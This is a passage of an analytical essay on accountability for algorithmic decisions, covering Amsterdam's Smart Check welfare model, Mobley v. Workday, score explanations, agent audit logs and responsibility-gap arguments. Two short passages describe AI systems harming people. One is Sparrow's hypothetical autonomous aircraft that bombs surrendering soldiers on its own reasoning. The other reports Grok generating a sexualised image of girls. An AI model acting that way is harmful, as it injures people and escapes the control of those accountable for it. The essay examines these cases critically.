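All of these calculations rest on the assumption that the system predicts the right thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm understated Black patients' needs. It could do this even if it predicted costs very accurately, because the mistake was in choosing cost as the target.

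A benefits office has a similar problem, because it can only count the fraud it has found. Suppose younger and older claimants really commit fraud at the same rate, 4%, or 2,000 people in each group. In past years investigators concentrated on younger claimants, and caught three-quarters of the fraud in that group but only a quarter in the older one. The records would show 1,500 frauds by younger claimants and 500 by older ones, which gives the rates of 3% and 1% in the example above. A system trained on those records would rate younger claimants as three times as likely to commit fraud, and a test against the same records would confirm it. If the city used the system to choose whom to investigate, it would find still more fraud among younger claimants.

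Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. The philosopher Christine Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to pick it up from the data. Susienka also gives the example of a bank that would rather turn away some reliable borrowers than lend to a risky one. A rejected customer who sees only a score cannot know that the bank made this choice.

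### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make most of these choices when it built Smart Check, a machine learning model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, but they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began work in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid anything like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

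The city took great care with the model. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and people could see how each fact affected the score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights. According to the entry, after the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

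The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. The council still thought the project should end, and wrote in March 2022 that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam chose the false-positive share as its measure of fairness. This is the number of applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged, divided by all applicants in that group, honest or not. The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on this measure and three others.

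| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four rows indicate that the model was biased in favor of Dutch applicants, but an official who looked only at the second row would conclude that it was biased against them.

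The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers showed the reverse pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

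To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the opposite among those who had not. The two groups were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong widened, as expected from the arithmetic. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too.

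In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because the pilot covered so few applications.

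Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

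Critics of the project raised concerns that equal error rates would not have addressed. According to the Pulitzer Center, advocates for welfare recipients wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living, how much recipients have to document, and officials' distrust of them. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor who learned of the project only in the month the city had set for its launch, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to assistance who had not applied. Offering a right of appeal might not have helped much either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI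 only slightly.

### Whether the supplier answers too

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it was both developer and deployer. The hypothetical city bought its system, and if it discriminates, the firm that sold it will probably say that the city made the decisions. An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing this defence in employment law.

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and had his rejection by 1:50 a.m.

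Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software supplier can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discard everyone over 40, because the product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools do take part. Employers remain liable for functions they delegate, so both employer and supplier can be liable.

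Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not know. The employers do not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Treating the supplier as the employers' agent means it can be held liable. Lin nevertheless dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. Those claims require a specific practice that significantly disadvantages a protected group, but they do not require intent.

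Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight" of hiring. In court it argued that it does not recommend applicants, although one of its tools rates how well a candidate's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin replied that the claim concerns participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. She let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people based on signs such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

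The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify the case as a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair challenge on causation, though the experiences of people who joined a lawsuit are a poor measure of rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software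 discriminates.

The statutes in *Mobley* cover employment, so they would not help a benefit claimant. But the city's supplier looks more like Workday, as Mobley describes it, than like the maker of a spreadsheet, because the supplier's score helps determine whose payments stop.

### Human bias as a defence

When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had just found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans. Caseworkers are also harder to audit than a model. An auditor can run a model twice on the same application, changing one fact, to see whether the score changes. That test wouldn't work on a caseworker, who will remember the file and may not know why she found it suspicious.

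This objection shows that returning to human judgement is itself a decision that officials have to defend. Amsterdam learned how its caseworkers' errors were distributed because it was building a model to compare with them, and it has since repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. A city that rejects a model for bias should at least measure the bias in the human process it keeps.

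The objection does not show that the model is fairer. In its pilot, Smart Check's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers' had been. The ease of auditing a model also matters little if nobody audits it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. In *Mobley*, according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyse age.

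Even a careful audit finds bias only in the groups it examines. De Zwart warned Amsterdam that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The city never checked how Smart Check treated parents, but journalists found that the model was more likely to flag them wrongly.

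## Transparency, explanation and accountability

The simplest argument for transparency is that people can't object to an error they can't discover. Journalists needed data about the model and its results to find that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents. But people who ask the city for transparency may want any of four things. The first is access to information, such as the firm's test results. The second is a causal explanation of an output, such as which facts in the claimant's file raised her score. The third is a justification of the decision, meaning the reasons that entitled the city to stop her money. The fourth is accountability, meaning that someone has a duty to face consequences if those reasons turn out to be bad. The city could publish every test result and explain every score without justifying any stopped payment or answering to anyone for it.

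### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens uses the term "forum" for the person or body that can question and judge an actor, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or even a journalist.

The actor can face consequences other than a fine. A minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective at getting people redress. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Open government gives a forum the facts it needs, but publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

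People also use "accountable" as a compliment. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. A firm that advertises "accountable AI" is usually claiming the virtue, so a buyer can reasonably ask which forum can hold the firm to account.

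Many developers publish a model report, which describes a model's purpose, test results and known limits. Some also supply a tool that explains individual outputs. The table compares both with Bovens's definition of accountability.

| Element | Published model report | Explanation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Anyone who reads it | Whoever sees the explanation |
| Obligation | Only if a law or contract creates one | Only if a law or contract creates one |
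| Explanation and justification of conduct | How the firm built and tested the system, and perhaps why it thought the system fit to sell | Why the score was high, which is not anyone's conduct |
| Questions | None | A few, if the reader can change the inputs |
| Judgement | Readers can form their own | Readers can form their own |
| Consequences | Bad publicity at most | None |

Both can still be useful to a forum that already exists. If the firm admits in its report that the system flags too many people with two part-time jobs, a city councillor can ask officials why they bought it anyway, and the council can cut the budget.

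### Telling the claimant why her score was high

Suppose the city starts telling claimants which facts raised their scores. Many tools do this by dividing the score among the facts that went into it. A popular one, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory called the Shapley value, which adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score.

Two facts matter in the claimant's file: her declared income is lower than her employer's record, and she has two part-time jobs. With neither fact her score would be 0.02. The income mismatch alone would bring it to 0.40 and the two jobs alone to 0.10, but together they bring it to 0.80. Their contributions are

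mismatch: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.02) + (0.80 − 0.10)] = 0.54

two jobs: ½ × [(0.10 − 0.02) + (0.80 − 0.40)] = 0.24

The contributions add up to 0.78, the gap between 0.02 and 0.80. The city writes to her that the mismatch added 54 points and the two jobs added 24.

If her employer filed late, this letter lets her send in her payslips and show that the mismatch is a mistake. It also lets her object that having two jobs is not a sign of dishonesty. If her neighbours receive similar letters, an advice centre can collect them and notice a pattern that no single claimant could see.

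She may also misread the 24 points attributed to her second job. If the city flags every score above 0.5, the system would not have flagged her without that job, because her score would have been 0.40. But subtracting 24 points from her score of 0.80 leaves 0.56, which wrongly suggests that it would have flagged her anyway. The 24 points are the job's average effect over different orders of adding the factors, not the amount her score would fall if she had only one job.

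Even a perfect explanation of the score would not tell her why the city was entitled to stop her payment. If the scores are well calibrated, one in five people with a score of 0.80 is honest. Someone at city hall decided that this error rate was acceptable for stopping a person's rent money before anyone had phoned her. The reasons for and against that rule include the law on suspending benefits and the harm a wrong suspension does, neither of which is a feature in the model. If she asks why her money stopped and an official mentions her two jobs, the official has explained her score but not the city's decision to act on it.

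If the caseworker opens the file and finds a signed statement about undeclared wages, she has a good reason to act, even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at its score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, similarly concludes that the final decision is what people need to be able to explain. He would allow opaque AI in high-risk work if the human decision-maker can give reasons that do not refer to it, and would avoid arrangements in which people merely check its outputs. At city hall, the score could decide which files a caseworker opens, and she could be allowed to stop a payment only on evidence she can cite. This would help the claimant more than a list of features would, but the caseworker would need more than two minutes per file.

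### The case for transparency

One argument for explanations is that they might improve decisions. People who use an accurate system do not necessarily make accurate decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could consult an AI system that was right 86% of the time were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. An explanation might have helped them see when to defer to the system. Explanations can also help an organisation correct its process after a complaint.

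Computational reliabilists would rely on a system's record instead. But Durán and Pozzi (2025) observe in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that trust, in the usual philosophical sense, requires something beyond reliance, such as responsibility.

Explanations can also expose wrongdoing. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. A city that wants its staff to notice discrimination should therefore not let them choose whether to see the explanations, especially if it rewards them for the number of payments they stop.

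The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives a reason for explanation that does not depend on better results. He sees responsibility as a relation between those who act and those affected, whom he calls "patients" in the old sense of people to whom something is done. On this view, as on Buddeberg's, the claimant is owed an explanation she can understand and use, even if her appeal is hopeless.

### The case against relying on it

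Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding or governing it. Disclosure can bury the important fact among many others. It can also achieve nothing if the people who learn of a problem cannot make anyone fix it.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that the explanations a tool produces after a decision could shift blame away from the people who deserve it. People tend to blame an agent according to its reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem blameworthy. A developer who wants to avoid scrutiny could encourage this impression.

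Explanations could also shift blame onto the person harmed by the decision. Some tools produce counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. The city might write, "If you had reported your second job by 1 March, your payments would have continued." This is useful if she can act on it next time, but it also makes the lost rent sound like her own doing, although she chose neither the features nor the rule that a confirmed flag stops payment. Lima and colleagues argue that such explanations give people a false sense of control, partly because they may describe the system poorly or suggest changes that a person cannot make, such as providing collateral for a loan when she has none.

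They recommend simpler models that people can follow directly, and a record of the human decisions at each stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its failures. The record would have to include the city's decision to buy the system and why it wanted one, which no explanation of a score would reveal.

### Experiments on explanations and blame

Psychologists can test a prediction of the argument about shifting blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 209 Americans to read about a firm whose AI system rejected a job applicant. One group received no explanation, another read that the applicant lacked experience, and a third read that the system rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the firm using it deserved.

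The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone. The sexist explanation made them blame the developer and the firm more, but not the system. A second study, with 406 participants, concerned a hospital whose system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. The pattern was broadly the same, and people blamed all three parties more if she died. So people responded to what an explanation revealed, while simply being given one had little effect. This supports the view of transparency as evidence, although few real systems would produce an explanation stating that someone was rejected for being a woman.

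People who have used a system might react differently from people who have only read about one. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, had 410 participants sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app. For about half of them, the app highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced its classification and showed similar examples. Participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and poisoned a friend. Those who had seen explanations blamed the app less (3.72 against 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) but did not blame themselves significantly more.

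A follow-up with 501 participants tested three kinds of explanation separately and found no significant effect on blame for the app. The average blame rating was 4.72 in the group without explanations and between 4.53 and 4.62 in the other three. Even in the first study, the effect was small, and it contradicted the worry that explanations make the machine seem more to blame.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately made wrong half the time. The features that influenced each recommendation were shown to 102 participants and hidden from the other 98. Participants who found the system more transparent also assigned it more responsibility (a path coefficient of 0.664), and those who assigned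 it more responsibility more often abandoned a correct judgement for the system's wrong one (0.327). The product of these coefficients, 0.217, is the indirect effect of perceived transparency on such switching. Perceived transparency also had a direct effect in the other direction (−0.255), so it seemed both to help people resist bad advice and to make them more willing to defer.

The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not assign the feeling that the system was transparent, which weakens the evidence. Someone inclined to think well of computers might call the system clear and also hold it responsible. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with how much responsibility participants gave the system, too weak in a sample of 200 to rule out chance. This does not show that giving the city's caseworkers explanations would make them feel less responsible, though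 it would be sensible for the city to check.

People who blame a machine may shift some of that blame to the victim or the user when a court tells them that a machine cannot be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases of harm involving generative AI, but did not test explanations. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. When they then had to divide all the fault among people and companies, some of the system's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. If a jury blamed the city's software, the claimant could end up with part of that blame.

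Together, these experiments give little evidence that ordinary explanations reliably shift blame in either direction. They also measure whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves it.

### Records of what an AI agent did

An explanation of a single score is of limited use when an AI agent has taken dozens of steps with tools from several companies. Investigators need to know which step caused the harm and who was responsible for it, and ordinary logs make this hard to determine. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that, on one benchmark, the best methods that used an AI model as a judge identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the faulty step only 14.2% of the time.

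Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose recording provenance, a traceable history of how each component and each party contributed to an outcome. They measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had that party's decisions been absent).

Suppose the city replaces its scoring system with an agent that fetches wage records through another company's tool and suspends payments itself. In the claimant's case, the chance of a wrongful suspension was 0.9. It would have been 0.3 if the firm had not let the agent act without confirmation, 0.1 if the city had not allowed the agent to suspend payments, and 0.2 if the toolmaker had not chosen to supply last year's records. Subtracting each of these from 0.9 gives contributions of 0.6 for the firm, 0.8 for the city and 0.7 for the toolmaker.

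Hu and colleagues then make each party's responsibility proportional to its contribution, but only if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm. If the toolmaker could not have foreseen that anyone would stop benefits based on its records, its share falls from the second largest to zero. The firm and the city bear responsibility in the ratio 3:4. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap but failed to.

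The formula doesn't fully settle how responsibility is divided. A ratio of 3:4 could mean 43% for the firm and 57% for the city, or 30% and 40%, with the remaining 30% for the institutions. Someone also has to decide which party answers for each component, what each party could have foreseen, and how much weight to give legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility. People will disagree about these judgements for the same reasons they disagree about blame now, although good records would narrow the disagreement.

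Du and Chen concentrate on making the record hard to falsify. In their system, Audita, every participant signs each command cryptographically and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. The system seals the messages into a log that anyone holding a copy of the seal can check for changes. After an accident, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then tests the others by replaying events without them. A command whose removal alone would have prevented the harm gets a grade of 1. If either of two commands would have caused the harm on its own, only removing both would have prevented it, and each gets ½. These grades are degrees of causal responsibility and need not add up to 1, so they cannot serve directly as shares of a compensation bill.

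Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as a negligence lawyer would, so it can show that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference. Du and Chen prove that even malicious insiders cannot make the system find a participant culpable if that participant has followed its registered duties, provided that investigators can rerun the components exactly, participants influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. If a commercial model gives different answers on different runs, replaying it yields only statistical evidence.

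The city would find the assumption about the recorded channel the hardest to meet. The log might prove that the agent suspended the claimant's payments at 9:14 on the basis of last year's wage record, but it would not record a manager telling staff in the corridor to dismiss fewer flags. The guarantee for those who follow the rules also depends on what the rules require. If the city never registered a duty to telephone claimants before stopping their money, failing to call would not breach any registered duty, and the audit could find every participant blameless. Du and Chen sensibly offer their verdicts as input to human and legal judgement.

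### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring some transparency from the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

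New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act uses the same revenue threshold, also requires published frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

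These laws come much closer to Bovens's definition than a voluntary model report does. The developer must account for an incident to a public authority and can face a financial penalty if it doesn't. Illinois also requires an auditor, who can check the developer's claims. But California's penalties are for failing to publish or report, making false statements, and violating the developer's own framework. A developer that wrote a modest framework, followed it and reported an accident on time would have complied even if the accident hurt many people.

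In California and New York, the state attorney general sues for the penalty. An injured person cannot claim damages under either law and would have to sue under another one. The published framework might help that person show what the developer knew, though the developer may try to use its published warnings as a defence.

The benefit claimant would get even less from these laws. A firm that sells fraud scores to cities is unlikely to be a large frontier developer, and a wrongly stopped payment is far smaller than the incidents legislators had in mind. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

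## The argument that AI leaves no one to blame

Records and disclosure can lead the claimant to whoever is to blame for her lost rent, but only if somebody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, there may be nobody. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee its behaviour well enough.
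2. With some learning machines, no designer, manufacturer or operator has enough of either.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. When such a machine does serious harm, someone ought to be responsible.
5. So some of the harm that these machines do falls into a responsibility gap.

Matthias concentrates on the first two premises and starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that and the owner could not have controlled it.

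No manual can fully describe a machine that changes its own rules. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour while an important meeting goes ahead. The manufacturer may prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The lifts learn by trial and error, so their designer has to permit some errors. Programmers had already lost some control with neural networks. They can check a conventional program line by line, but they can only test a neural network, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly.

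The city's system would fit this description if the firm had designed it to retrain every night on the caseworkers' latest decisions. By March it would differ from the version the firm tested in January, and the caseworkers' habits would have helped shape it. A system that the firm trained only once fits less well, because the firm can keep testing the same version that the city uses.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

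Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and nobody gave a confused order. The aircraft had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The bombing would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

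Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to learn from experience, so blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more freely the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and a machine can't suffer.

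Sparrow then adds the principle that someone must be able to take responsibility for every death in war, because killing people otherwise treats them "like vermin", and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that there will be accidents for which nobody is responsible, but argues that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

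Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but combat may become too fast for this. Human approval may also achieve little if the person giving it relies on an AI system to tell friend from foe. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, a UN panel has reported on a drone in Libya that may have hunted down retreating soldiers without any data link to an operator.

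### Control and foresight

The same chapter argues that neither Matthias nor Sparrow has shown that a gap must exist. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. On this view the driver is responsible for the injury, although the punishment might be light or none. Likewise, the city did not control the claimant's score, but it chose to buy the system and act on its flags.

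Foresight works in much the same way. With a false-positive rate of 1%, nobody could have known in January that the system would flag this particular claimant. But if errors are independent, the probability that it would flag none of the 98,000 honest claims is 0.99 to the power of 98,000, which is a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. The officials could therefore be practically certain that this type of error would occur.

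Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic about most lifts cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but the officials made one decision about all claimants rather than deciding this claimant's case individually, and the error rate was what they needed to know to make that decision well.

Deciding how broadly to define a "type" of harm is more difficult. Nobody could have foreseen that this claimant would be flagged on this Tuesday, but if the type is as broad as "something goes wrong", everyone could have foreseen it and the knowledge condition would never excuse anybody. A sensible test is whether a careful person in that position would have had reason to guard against harm of roughly this kind. A wrongful suspension clearly passes. If the system instead linked a woman's file to a former household and sent her violent ex-husband a letter showing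 her new address, a fraud team might well not have foreseen this, though a privacy specialist probably would have.

Both sides of the debate use child soldiers as an example. Sparrow thinks that children in combat are too independent for their officers to control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves, and that autonomous weapons will be in the same position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who handed over the gun. This seems right, but arming a child is wrong even if the child never fires, so the officer is at fault from the start. Because buying a well-tested fraud system is not wrong in the same way, the example supports the reply less than it first appears to.

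In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) give another reason to doubt the first two premises. They call the conditions of knowledge and control a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people often lack insight into, and control over, their own behaviour. If a caseworker can be responsible for acting on a hunch she cannot explain, an opaque score should not automatically excuse her either.

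### When everyone took due care

These replies show that someone may be responsible for taking a risk, but not that they were wrong to take it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement, which was correct.

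Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways of denying that this leaves a gap. One is to say that nobody violated the accepted standard. A factory's customer may agree to take batches in which up to 2.5% of the goods are defective, and perhaps a diagnostic system that is right 97.5% of the time meets a similar standard. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the patient, unlike the factory's customer, had no say in the limit.

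The other way is to trace the decision back to a person. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that anyone who delegates a task remains responsible for the outcome. If a hospital lets software allocate scarce beds by a weighted lottery, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. By this reasoning, the radiologist is responsible for the missed diagnosis. Yet he had a good reason to defer to the system, and people would have criticised him more if he had overruled it and been wrong. We can therefore trace the decision to someone who can explain it but does not deserve blame for it.

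Lang and colleagues conclude that there is a responsibility gap, and recommend that clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily share responsibility for harm that is not their fault.

The city could face a similar case even if it had done everything well. Suppose it tested the system for a year, made caseworkers phone every claimant before stopping a payment, and gave them an hour per file. An employer's new payroll software merges the claimant's record with another woman's because they share a name and date of birth. The system flags her, her file appears to confirm the flag, and she misses three calls because someone has stolen her phone. Her payments stop, and it is hard to see whom to blame.

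This is a responsibility gap only if someone *ought* to be to blame, which is the fourth premise. The same thing could have happened in an office with paper files, and most people would have called it bad luck. Matthias accepts this for simpler machines. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. So he needs to explain why accidents with learning machines are different.

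Matthias's explanation seems to be that blameless errors will become more common. A large automated system may well produce more of them in a year than a small office would. But errors become easier to foresee as they become more common, and officials who have seen thirty mistaken identities have no excuse for failing to guard against another. The harms that remain blameless are either unforeseeable or the result of a reasonable risk. That is a smaller category than Matthias had in mind, though a single harm in it could still be terrible.

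### Whether the machine could be responsible

Most writers on the subject think that today's AI systems cannot be morally responsible, partly because responsible agents act voluntarily and for reasons of their own. The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* that being responsible means having to justify what one did (summarised under the same title by Rigley, 2022). On his account, a machine has no beliefs or desires to act on. If someone asks why it did something, it can at best supply the causes of its output, which do not justify anything.

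Chatbots have made this argument look weaker, because they readily produce sentences that sound like justifications or even remorse. In January 2026 several news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects the headlines. Newsweek's read "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", while CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* did mention that a user had asked for the apology.

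Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) explains that one user had asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note", and it produced a letter expressing deep regret. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok dismissed the image as "just pixels". Neither letter is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought or intended to do. A person can also write an insincere apology, but if they published the opposite on the same day, they would be expected to explain why.

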